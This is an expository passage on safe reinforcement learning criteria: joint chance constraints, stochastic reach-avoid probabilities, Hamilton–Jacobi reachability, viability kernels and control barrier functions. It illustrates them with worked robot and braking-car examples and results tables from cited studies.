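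Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 30 random seeds on three tasks. EcoAnt is a four-legged walker with a limited battery, PointGoal is based on the Safety Gymnasium task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. The table shows the average probability of exceeding the cost limit in the second half of training, followed by the average reward.

| Algorithm | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
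|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 48 | 4.5%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 1.0 |
| CPO, counting violations | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4%, 1321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.0 |

CVaR-CPO and CPPO limit the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost among the worst 2% of runs. Canary had the lowest violation probability on all three tasks. It met the 2% limit for every seed on EcoAnt and for 87% of seeds on both PointGoal and IcyLake. CVaR-CPO also met the limit for 87% of seeds on PointGoal, with more reward than Canary, but for only 53% on IcyLake and none on EcoAnt.

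This caution lowered Canary's reward. On EcoAnt, it exceeded the limit only a tenth as often as the rule allowed and earned 81, while CPO earned 203 but narrowly broke the rule. A less cautious formula could be dangerous, though. One based on a normal distribution of total costs would have underestimated the violation probability on EcoAnt by a factor of about two million.

Canary's statistical advantage also depends on costs that occur in most runs, such as battery use. Tangri and Calliess showed that the relative error of its estimates stays bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks only if the share of runs with any cost is larger than $\varepsilon$. Only 1% of Shortcut's runs have any cost. The mean and variance of the cost are as hard to estimate as the violation probability when a good policy almost never enters the region.

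## Scoring the probability that a run meets the goal

A run either meets a region goal or does not, so the most direct score for a policy is the probability that its runs succeed. Limits on total cost affect this probability only indirectly. Stochastic reachability, a branch of control theory, provides methods for computing and maximizing this probability.

In 2008, Abate, Prandini and colleagues explained why noise calls for such a score in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. Whether a system without noise will enter a set is a yes/no question, but noise can make some runs enter it and others not, so the answer becomes a probability. In their running example, a controller has to keep every room of a building within a temperature range, but can heat only one room at a time. The disturbances follow a normal distribution, which has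 no upper limit, so a large enough one can push a room out of range whatever the controller does. A designer who demanded certainty would therefore have to reject every controller, including one that succeeds in 99.9% of runs.

Keeping the probability of safety close to 1 also becomes harder as the horizon grows. If a policy stays safe with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the past, its probability of staying safe is 0.90 over 10 steps and 0.13 over 200. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) notes that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

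A threshold such as 99% is easy to interpret because the yard manager can expect at most one failure per hundred runs. But the manager has to decide what counts as a run, since a threshold of 99% per delivery allows about ten failures in 1,000 deliveries, while a threshold of 99% for the whole set requires a 99% chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure.

### Recursions that multiply or select

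Let $\mathbf{1}_S(s)$ be 1 if the state $s$ is in the safe region $S$ and 0 otherwise. The product of these numbers over a run is 1 if the run stays in $S$ throughout, and a single unsafe step makes it 0. The probability of remaining in $S$ is therefore the expected product,

$$\Pr(\text{remain in } S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}_S(s_t)\Big].$$

Abate and colleagues maximize it by working backwards from the last step. The best achievable probability from state $s$ at step $t$ satisfies

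$$V_T(s) = \mathbf{1}_S(s), \qquad V_t(s) = \mathbf{1}_S(s)\,\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

The starting states where $V_0$ is at least 0.99 are those from which some policy can stay safe with at least that probability. Equivalently, one can minimize the probability of ever leaving $S$, scoring each run by the largest value of $1 - \mathbf{1}_S(s_t)$ over its steps.

Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, extended the method to reach-avoid goals. For a target $G$ and an unsafe region $U$ that do not overlap, the recursion starts from $V_T(s) = \mathbf{1}_G(s)$ and continues with

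$$V_t(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in G, \\ 0 & \text{if } s \in U, \\ \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If $U$ is empty, this gives the best probability of simply reaching $G$.

These recursions return a fixed value if the run has already succeeded or failed, and the expected future value otherwise. An ordinary Bellman equation adds a reward at each step, which would be wrong here because it could count more than one success in a run or let a later success cancel an earlier failure.

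The reach-avoid probability can still be written as an expected sum of rewards if the run ends when it enters the target or the unsafe region. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) use this stopping rule in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, with a reward of 1 for arriving at the target. They warn that random stopping times make the choice of reward delicate. Suppose every run eventually ends, and the reward is 1 in the target, −1 in the unsafe region and 0 elsewhere. Maximizing the expected total then maximizes the reach-avoid probability. Adding 1 to every reward would not change the best policy over a fixed number of steps, but here it gives the robot 1 for each step of delay and only 2 for arriving, so the best policy is to delay.

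Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, found that the product form and the sum form give equivalent results even when the controller has only noisy measurements of the state. The sum form simplifies the score only by enlarging the state. They also note that a calculation that wrongly assumes perfect measurements may overestimate the probability of staying safe.

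The main practical obstacle is the number of states, because computers usually solve the recursions on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. One way around this is to use dynamic programming only to choose the reference signals that an ordinary controller follows, as Schmid, Choi and colleagues (2026) do in *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures*. They tested the method on a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables.

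### A chain with one undecided state

Suppose a robot is in a state from which each step takes it to the target with probability 0.1 and into the unsafe region with probability 0.01. Otherwise, it stays where it is. Let $v_n$ be the probability of reaching the target within $n$ steps without entering the unsafe region first. The recursion is

$$v_0 = 0, \qquad v_n = 0.1 + 0.89\,v_{n-1},$$

which gives 0.1, 0.189, 0.268 and so on, up to 0.626 after ten steps. By then, 6% of runs have entered the unsafe region and 31% are still undecided. With no time limit, $v = 0.1 + 0.89v$, so $v = 0.1/0.11 = 0.909$.

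A learning algorithm with discount factor $\gamma$ solves a slightly different equation,

$$v = \gamma\,(0.1 + 0.89\,v), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{0.1\,\gamma}{1 - 0.89\,\gamma}.$$

The algorithm gives 0.615 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 0.833 for $\gamma = 0.99$, although the robot's chance of success is 0.909 in both cases. These values are too low because the algorithm counts a success after $n$ steps as $\gamma^n$ of a success. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this is equivalent to imposing a random deadline. At every step, the run has a probability $1 - \gamma$ of being out of time, so the average deadline is about 20 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

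The longer the task, the more discounting understates the probability of success. If a robot is certain to arrive after exactly 100 steps, a learner with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives it a value of 0.37. The learner would rank a policy that arrives after 10 steps in only 80% of runs and otherwise fails higher, with a value of 0.72. To rank the two correctly, the learner would need a discount factor above about 0.9975.

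### A one per cent chance of disaster

With the 200-step horizon, this criterion picks Shortcut for the yard robot, at 0.99 against 0.90 for Long, the next best.

One objection to the reach-avoid probability is that it counts all failures equally, although Shortcut's leave the robot lying in the forklift lane and Long's only make a parcel late. Choosing the policy with the higher probability means accepting a 1% chance of disaster to avoid a 10% chance of delay. Over 100,000 deliveries, Shortcut would leave the robot in the lane about 1,000 times.

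Supporters of the criterion can reply that the yard manager asked the wrong question. If lateness is tolerable, the deadline should be longer, and with no deadline the criterion selects Long, which succeeds with probability 1. If the deadline matters but accidents matter more, the manager can maximize the probability of arriving subject to a separate limit on the probability of entering the lane. As with a budget on first entries, a limit of 1% still selects Shortcut, while a limit of zero selects Long. Supporters can add that Long's zero probability of entering the lane is partly a feature of the model, since a real robot could end up there on any route.

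The reply is sound, but a single probability is not enough when some failures are much worse than others. The manager still has to decide how much risk of each kind to accept.

### Minimizing cost under a probability threshold

Maximizing the probability of success can be expensive, because it spends any amount of time or energy on a tiny improvement. Many designers would rather choose a sufficient probability $\alpha$ and minimize cost among the policies that achieve it:

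$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_\pi(\text{goal met}) \ge \alpha.$$

This condition is a joint chance constraint, where "joint" means that it covers all the steps of a run together. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses the maximization problem as a preliminary check, since the constraint can be met only if the safest policy meets it.

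*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* shows that the best policy can be a random mixture of two deterministic ones, as under a cost budget, and that it needs a yes/no memory of whether the run has been safe so far. Once a run has failed, no later action can make it count as safe, so the policy can ignore safety and just minimize cost. The paper calls such policies "controversial" for many applications.

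A probability threshold can also lead a policy to abandon deliveries on purpose. Suppose that in the yard, a trip by Shortcut or Edge uses 40 units of battery charge on average, a trip by Long uses 100, and Parked uses none. If the manager requires a reach-avoid probability of 0.9, Shortcut exceeds the requirement. The policy that meets it with the least charge on average therefore takes Shortcut in 91% of runs and leaves the robot at the depot in the other 9%. This meets the threshold exactly and reduces average use from 40 to 36.4 units, but the saving comes entirely from the abandoned deliveries.

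Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, argue that such savings are meaningless when failure is irreversible, as when an aircraft burns less fuel because it crashed. They accept the trade-off when a violation is mild and temporary, such as a building being three degrees too warm for a while.

Their remedy is to count only the cost of successful runs. In their smallest example, a policy chooses once between an action that costs nothing and always fails and one that costs 1 and succeeds half the time. With a success threshold of 25%, the only optimal policy under the usual objective is to toss a fair coin between the two actions, which succeeds in 25% of runs. Under the new objective, always choosing the second action is also optimal, and it succeeds in 50% of runs. The coin toss remains optimal, so the new objective removes the reward for failing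 but doesn't force the policy to do better than the threshold.

To solve the new problem, Schmid and colleagues add the cost so far to the state and treat failure as a state that the run can never leave. A final decision determines whether the run's cost counts. The counted successes must make up at least a share $\alpha$ of all runs, so the method may also exclude some high-cost successes. In simulations of a delivery robot with a threshold of 60%, the usual policy sometimes gave up and otherwise took a long, safe route. Its successful runs cost 21.8 on average, compared with 19.7 for the new policy, which risked high-cost failures.

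### Reach-avoid probability certificates

These methods assume a known model. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, by Pan, Wu and colleagues, introduces RAPCPO (Reach-Avoid Probability-Constrained Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm for the same kind of problem when the learner can only observe runs. From states where some policy can succeed with probability at least $p$, the objective is to achieve at least that probability at the lowest cost. From all other states, the objective is to make success as likely as possible.

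The algorithm relies on reach-avoid probability certificates, which are functions on states that never exceed the policy's true reach-avoid probability. The discounted recursion of the previous example produces one, since discounting can only lower the computed value. But it is hard to learn from because, outside the target, it gives the learner no signal until a run arrives. A learner that is also trying to minimize cost may then learn to stay near the start.

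Pan and colleagues therefore use a recursion with two additional functions. With the signs turned around so that high values are good, and with values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, it is

$$W(s) = \min\Big\{ h(s),\ \max\big\{ g(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')] \big\} \Big\}.$$

Here $h$ is −1 in the unsafe region and 1 elsewhere, while $g$ is 1 in the target and negative elsewhere. The original formulation treats low values as good, so its operator is a maximum of a minimum. The recursion fixes $W$ at 1 in the target and at −1 in the unsafe region. Elsewhere, $W$ is the larger of $g$ and the discounted expected value of the next state. Since $g$ can increase as the robot approaches the target, it can guide the learner before any run gets there.

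For $\gamma < 1$ the recursion has exactly one bounded solution. The main theorem states that wherever $W(s)$ is positive, the true reach-avoid probability from $s$ is at least $W(s)$. In the one-state chain, with $g$ low enough not to matter, the bound is

$$W = \frac{0.09\,\gamma}{1 - 0.89\,\gamma},$$

which is 0.553 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 0.749 for $\gamma = 0.99$. These figures are lower than those of the plain discounted recursion because failure now scores −1 instead of 0. Even as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound rises only to 0.818, which is the probability of success minus the probability of failure. The theorem is therefore safe to rely on but can reject policies that meet the threshold.

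To correct for discounting, Pan and colleagues divide $W$ by a compensation factor, the average of $\gamma^n$ over successful runs, where $n$ is the number of steps to the target. In the chain, this factor is 0.676 for $\gamma = 0.95$, and the corrected value is 0.818. The correction removes the effect of discounting but not the effect of scoring failure as −1.

The corrected value is a training surrogate and not a certified bound, because the algorithm has to estimate the factor from the successful runs it has seen. An underestimate makes the corrected value too high. If the algorithm learned 0.5 instead of 0.676 in the chain, the corrected value would be 1.1, which is impossible for a probability.

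In states where the corrected value is below $p$, RAPCPO trains the policy only to raise that value. In all other states, it also trains the policy to reduce cost. When the two aims conflict, it removes the part of each update that works against the other. Pan and colleagues prove that training converges almost surely to a local optimum, but only for the surrogate problem, so the theorem does not guarantee that the final policy meets the threshold.

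### RAPCPO in simulation

Pan and colleagues tested RAPCPO with $p = 0.5$ on tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. PointGoal, FixedWing (an aircraft) and Pendulum have no noise. Safety Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Safety HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) add 10% noise to the actions. Among the comparison algorithms, RESPO, Sauté and CPPO work with a cost budget, another uses a fixed penalty, and RC-PPO targets minimum-cost reach-avoid problems without noise.

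The table shows the share of runs that reached the target, first with the plain discounted recursion and then with the new one. Both used the compensation factor and the same amount of training. The other columns give the average cost over all runs.

| Task | Arrivals, plain recursion | Arrivals, RAPCPO | Cost, RAPCPO | Cost, Sauté | Cost, RC-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 45% | 78% | 62 | 74 | 108 |
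| FixedWing | 47% | 88% | 37 | 44 | 57 |
| Safety Hopper | 32% | 94% | 43 | 57 | 65 |
| Safety HalfCheetah | 44% | 80% | 43 | 51 | 71 |

The new recursion had the larger effect on how often runs reached the goal, which supports the argument about sparse signals. With equal training, RC-PPO reached the goal in 62% of runs on PointGoal and 74% on FixedWing, so RAPCPO had lower costs and was more reliable on those tasks. Policies trained with Sauté and CPPO often kept costs low by waiting somewhere safe without finishing the task. The comparison with these budget methods is less decisive because the problem can't be stated directly in their framework, so they were trained on a substitute with a shaped reward. Their cost budget was set to RAPCPO's average cost.

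The threshold $p$ served more as a tuning parameter than as a guarantee. Arrival rates far exceeded the required 50% because updates kept raising the reach-avoid value even in states that already met the threshold, but none of the rates in the table is close to 99%. On Safety Hopper, values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave high arrival rates at moderate cost. With $p = 0$, the robot hardly moved. From 0.8 upwards, cost rose sharply with little gain in arrivals.

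### Learning the probability itself

Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, add the remaining time to the state and freeze the run once it enters the target or the unsafe region. They give a single reward at the end for success and use no discounting. Standard algorithms can then learn the exact reach-avoid probability.

For systems that move continuously under random disturbances, the best reach-avoid probability also satisfies a partial differential equation. Hoshino and Nakahira first train on runs and then gradually add a penalty for violating this equation. They tested the method on a problem with one position variable and a known exact solution, using ten random seeds. A standard algorithm that learned only from runs always found a good policy but estimated the probabilities less accurately. A method that relied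 on the equation alone failed for six seeds, where it found a nearly trivial function that almost satisfied the equation but did not correctly identify which states could reach the target. The combined method succeeded for all ten seeds and was about as accurate as the equation-only method was on its four successful seeds.

The harder test was a simulated car that had to reach a controlled drift without spinning or leaving the road. Its state had eight variables, including the remaining time. Hoshino and Nakahira compared the learned probabilities with success rates in repeated simulations of each trained policy. The mean squared error was 0.0586 for the combined method, against 0.0657 and 0.0636 for two versions trained only on runs. The combined method was more accurate in states far from the training runs but less accurate near them. Its estimates were typically off by about 0.24, so they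 can separate promising states from hopeless ones but are much too coarse to check a 99% threshold.

Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, estimate the probability that a run meets the goal under a fixed policy. Their version of temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for a state towards 1 if the state is in the target, towards 0 if it is in the unsafe region, and otherwise towards the estimate for the next state. The method needs only sampled transitions, not a model of the system or the noise.

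It also needs every run to end in one of the two sets almost surely. In the Parked case, the robot's next state is always its present state, so the recursion only requires $V = V$, which any number satisfies, although the true probability is 0. A target is just as necessary. When Fontanari and colleagues trained a version on failures alone, it labelled every state unsafe, because an estimate of 0 everywhere satisfies that version's equation and nothing raises the estimates.

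The full method was checked on a race between two drones and on a one-legged hopping robot, each with a 12-dimensional state. For each of 1,000 states, 4,000 simulations and a 99.5% confidence interval were used to decide whether the true probability of meeting the goal was above or below 0.99. The result was inconclusive for fewer than 4.5% of states. The threshold was 0.99 because no finite number of trials can confirm a probability of exactly 1.

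The probabilistic method was compared with one that computes which states can succeed against the worst possible disturbances. At the standard settings, the probabilistic method made fewer errors of both kinds in the drone race. On the hopping robot, it almost never labelled a good state as bad, and its median rate of missed bad states was about four percentage points lower. However, it took about 8.5 hours for the hopping robot, while the worst-case method took six minutes.

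The estimates were less reliable away from the training data. In another test, a different policy controlled the hopping robot, and a shield switched to the original policy whenever the estimated probability of success fell below 0.99. At the noise level used in training, 97.2% of these runs succeeded. Fontanari and colleagues attribute the shortfall to states that the training runs had not covered well.

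Their simplest example shows that the probabilistic and worst-case answers can differ greatly. A point moves along a line, and random disturbances can be up to four times as strong as the control, though they are usually much weaker. The point can never reach the target from outside if the disturbances are always the worst possible, but when they are random, it reaches the target with high probability from a large part of the line.

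## Requiring that no run ever leaves the safe region

The strictest criterion for a region goal requires the system to stay in the safe region in every run that the model permits. This suits failures that nobody would accept even rarely, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), like Wagner and colleagues, object to positive cost budgets for hard constraints such as avoiding collisions.

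A worst-case criterion also needs only the limits of what can happen, not the probabilities. An engineer may know that the wind on a drone never exceeds 10 m/s without knowing how often it blows from each direction. Another driver may carelessly or deliberately make the most dangerous move possible, and past frequencies are a poor guide to an opponent's choices.

The criterion also forces the designer to look ahead, because a system can be beyond saving before anything has visibly gone wrong.

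### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It needs $v^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ m to stop. If the wall is 30 m away, a test of the car's current position would count it as safe. But even under full braking, the car will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

The car can still avoid the wall from every state in which its distance $d$ is at least $v^2/10$. These states form the largest safe set, which depends on the brakes and the road as well as on the position of the wall. On ice, with braking of only 2 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s would need 100 m. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) gives a similar example of a car approaching another from behind, in which the available braking and the closing speed determine whether any policy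 can prevent a crash.

### Controlled invariance and the viability kernel

A set $C$ is controlled-invariant if, in every state of $C$, some action is certain to keep the system in $C$:

$$\text{for every } s \in C \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } P(C \mid s,a) = 1.$$

A policy that always picks such an action keeps the system in $C$ forever. The largest safe set, or viability kernel, is the largest controlled-invariant set inside the safe region $S$. This set may be empty, but in a finite model it always exists, because the union of two controlled-invariant sets is also controlled-invariant.

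A computer can find the kernel by starting with the whole safe region and repeatedly deleting states that cannot stay. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this classical method as

$$K_0 = S, \qquad K_{k+1} = K_k \cap \{\, s : P(K_k \mid s,a) = 1 \text{ for some } a \,\}.$$

The set $K_k$ contains the states from which some policy can stay safe for the next $k$ steps.

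In a small grid version of the car example, the car is $d$ cells from the wall and has a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the driver can change the speed by at most one, and the car then moves at the new speed. A state is safe if $d \ge 1$. The table gives the smallest distance that remains in the set at each speed.

| Speed | Safe at this moment | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
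| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At distance 3 and speed 3, the hardest braking takes the car to distance 1 and speed 2. The first pass deletes that state because the next move covers at least one cell and ends at the wall. The second pass therefore deletes the state at distance 3 and speed 3. A third pass deletes nothing, so the remaining states are the kernel.

The deletions always end in a finite model. For continuous states, Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink to the kernel if the safe region is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously. Stopping early is unsafe because $K_1$ still contains the doomed state at distance 3 and speed 3.

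The condition $P = 1$ requires safety almost surely. In a finite model this is the same as requiring every run to stay safe, because a run that enters the unsafe region does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability.

### The worst-case Bellman equation

The margin function $m$ gives a second way to find the largest safe set. For a system without randomness, let $V(s)$ be the largest value of $\min_t m(s_t)$ that any policy can achieve from state $s$. With $s'$ for the next state, it satisfies

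$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ m(s),\ \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

The largest safe set consists of the states where $V(s) \ge 0$. For the car, let the margin be the distance $d$ to the wall, with negative values beyond it. Then $V = d - v^2/10$. At 20 m/s, $V$ is 10 m if the wall is 50 m away and −10 m if it is 30 m away.

An adversarial disturbance $w$ adds a second minimum:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ m(s),\ \max_a \min_w V\big(f(s,a,w)\big) \Big\},$$

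where $f$ gives the next state. The order of the inner operations lets the disturbance respond to the chosen action, so the policy has to prepare for the worst response. If wet patches can reduce the car's braking to anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², the worst case is 4 m/s² all the way, and the stopping distance rises to 50 m. A car at 20 m/s that is 45 m from the wall is then outside the largest safe set, although it would be inside on a dry road.

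For reach-avoid goals, Hsu and colleagues derive an equation with margins for both the safe region and the target. With positive values as good, it is

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ m_S(s),\ \max\big\{ m_G(s),\ \max_a V(s') \big\} \Big\}.$$

The system can reach the target safely exactly when $V(s) \ge 0$. An adversarial disturbance again adds a minimum after the choice of action.

In continuous time these conditions become Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equations, and the field is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The standard solvers work on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables give a trillion points. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that these solvers are practical for systems with at most six state variables. For larger systems, researchers learn $V$ with neural networks.

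### Why the equation is hard to learn

Learning algorithms usually start from a guess and repeatedly apply a Bellman equation to it. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) explains that this leads to the same solution from any guess if the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. The update for discounted reward is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, but the worst-case update is not a contraction.

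The parked robot is also a problem for this equation. If it stands two metres from the forklift lane, the equation reduces to $V = \min\{2, V\}$, which every number up to 2 satisfies, so a learner that starts with the guess −5 stays at −5.

An exact calculation can avoid this by starting from the margin, because each update then extends the horizon by one step. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also works over a bounded horizon and needs no discounting. Over an unlimited horizon, however, a neural network's error can make an estimate too low at any point in training, and the parked robot's equation would never raise it again.

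Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made the equation learnable by mixing in the present margin:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, m(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{ m(s),\ \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

This update is a contraction, so the parked robot's only possible value is now 2. As before, discounting acts as a random deadline. The solution approaches the true worst-case value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Ganai, Gao and Herbert list results from this method for a system with 18 state variables.

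Discounting also changes which states the method counts as safe. Suppose a crash is unavoidable in $n$ steps, and the margin is 1 until the crash and −1 from then on. The discounted value is $1 - 2\gamma^n$, which is positive when $\gamma^n$ is below one half. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the method therefore counts the state as safe if the crash is 69 or more steps away. If the car's controller acts 50 times per second, the car 30 m from the wall is 100 steps from its crash. Its value is 0.27, so the method counts it as safe. With $\gamma = 0.999$, its value is −0.81, so the method correctly counts it as unsafe, but the contraction is ten times weaker.

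Discounting never gives a negative value to a state from which the system can stay safe, so the computed set contains the whole kernel and possibly some states from which failure is unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues prove the opposite for their discounted reach-avoid equation, where the computed set always lies inside the true one and approaches it as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The results differ because a run that ends early counts as a success for avoidance, since it has stayed safe so far, but as a failure for reach-avoid, since it has not reached the target.

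*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes Fisac and colleagues for adding the discount ad hoc. Researchers still use discounted safety equations. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), for example, uses them to learn emergency manoeuvres from recorded data.

### Keeping the sign of the value

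El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount each margin along the run instead of mixing in the present one. In discrete time and for avoidance, the equation is

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ m(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s') \Big\},$$

and its solution is the best achievable value of $\min_t \gamma^t m(s_t)$. Multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign, so the zero boundary stays where it was. In the crash example the value is $-\gamma^n$, which is negative however far away the crash is. The update is also a contraction with factor $\gamma$.

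El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on a point pushed along a line by a force and on a Dubins car, a simple model with constant speed and limited steering. For the Dubins car, which had to avoid a circular region, the learned boundary of the safe set closely matched the one computed by a standard undiscounted solver. Both systems have at most three state variables, and the method had access to their dynamics. El-Hajj and colleagues leave three topics to later work: disturbances, reach-avoid goals, and whether training a neural network on this equation always converges.

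The correct sign of the value can be hard to detect. Over an unlimited horizon, every state from which the system can stay safe has a value of exactly 0, because the discounted margins shrink towards 0. A state that leads to a distant crash has a value just below 0. The experiments used a discount rate of 1 per second, so a crash ten seconds ahead counted at about 0.005% of its size. A small error in the network can easily hide a difference this small.

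Wang and Zhang object to discounting for this reason. Their method uses recorded runs to train a classifier for each set $K_1, K_2, \dots$. A recorded step is a positive example if it involves no violation and leads to a state in the previous set. The labels are 0 or 1 at every horizon, so the training signal does not weaken as the horizon grows.

A classifier that wrongly deletes a state can never restore it, and the mistake can spread to the states that lead there. The method therefore protects any recorded state that was followed by at least $k$ safe steps. On 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, it kept average cost within the limit on every task and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared, though keeping an average within a limit is weaker evidence than having no violations at all.

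### Looking further ahead with λ-reachability

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed to predict whether a humanoid robot would fall or hit an obstacle under a given walking policy. Their method estimates the worst future margin of that policy, so it does not search for the largest safe set. They argue that one-step updates pass information about a fall to earlier states only one step at a time, and that errors can build up in the process.

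Their update looks ahead a random number of steps $n$. With positive margins as safe, the learner moves its estimate towards

$$\min\{\, m(s_t),\ m(s_{t+1}),\ \dots,\ m(s_{t+n-1}),\ b \,\},$$

where $b$ is the current estimate $V(s_{t+n})$ with probability $\delta^n$ and otherwise a number too high to matter. The average look-ahead is $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps. The update is a contraction for any $\delta < 1$, and its solution approaches the true undiscounted value as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The designer can therefore reduce the error without losing the contraction.

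Chen and colleagues set both parameters to 0.99 in their main tests. Without a practical cut-off, the look-ahead then averages 100 steps, and each update roughly halves the distance between two guesses. In the crash example, the untruncated equation misjudges a doomed state only when the crash is at least 167 steps away. The discounted equation with $\gamma = 0.99$ misjudges it when the crash is at least 69 steps away.

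The tests used a Unitree G1 humanoid, first in simulation and then as a physical robot. Researchers pushed the physical robot or threw balls at it. The baseline was the discounted equation, with $\gamma$ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. For each method, the table shows how much of the available warning time it used before a violation, and what share of the states that led to a violation it judged safe.

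| Test | Warning time, λ-reachability | Warning time, discounted | Wrongly judged safe, λ-reachability | Wrongly judged safe, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 100% | 22% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 98% | 22% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 99% | 23% | 6.1% | 60% |
| Physical robot, flat ground | 81% | 62% | 20% | 45% |
| Physical robot, obstacles | 74% | 14% | 31% | 72% |

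Most of the gain in simulation came from looking further ahead. When Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0, which gives one-step updates without the usual discounting, the results were almost as poor as the baseline's. When the physical robot walked on flat ground, $\lambda = 0.5$ gave the earliest warnings, probably because sensor noise made the distant future harder to predict. The remaining errors are too large for an absolute guarantee, since even in simulation on rough ground, the method missed about one in sixteen of the states that led to a violation.

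### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the search over whole futures with a condition on the present state. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is non-negative only at safe states and requires that, wherever $h \ge 0$, some action achieves

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha\, h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $h$ starts at $h_0 \ge 0$, it can never fall below $h_0 e^{-\alpha t}$, so the system never leaves the set where $h \ge 0$. A larger $\alpha$ lets the system approach the boundary faster. Engineers also use barrier functions to prove that a finished policy is safe and to correct unsafe actions at run time.

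For the car, one barrier function is $h = d - v^2/10$. Under full braking, $h$ stays constant, so the condition holds and $h$ gives the whole kernel. Finding this function requires a formula for the stopping distance, and few real systems have one.

A designer might choose a simple rule, such as staying at least four seconds from the wall at the current speed. This gives $h = d - 4v$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ is the speed. Under full braking, $h$ changes at a rate of $20 - v$, which is never negative at speeds up to 20 m/s, so the rule is valid. But the safe set is much smaller than necessary, because the rule requires 80 m at 20 m/s, where the car needs only 40 m to stop, and 40 m at 10 m/s, where it needs only 10 m.

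A set can contain only recoverable states and still not be controlled-invariant. The states that satisfy a two-second rule at speeds up to 20 m/s form such a set, because the car can stop before the wall from any of them but can't always keep to the rule while stopping. If it brakes as hard as possible from 20 m/s, starting 40 m from the wall, it is still moving at 10 m/s when it is 10 m away, and the rule requires 20 m at that speed.

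Ganai, Gong and colleagues note that barrier functions tend to give conservative safe sets and that there is no systematic way to find such functions for general nonlinear systems. Hamilton–Jacobi methods compute the largest safe set but need far more computation.

### Earning reward inside the safe set

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called RCRL to avoid the performance loss that conservative barrier functions cause. RCRL learns the worst-case safety value and uses it as a constraint. The policy maximizes reward while keeping that value in the safe range from states where safety is possible, and minimizes the worst future violation from all other states.

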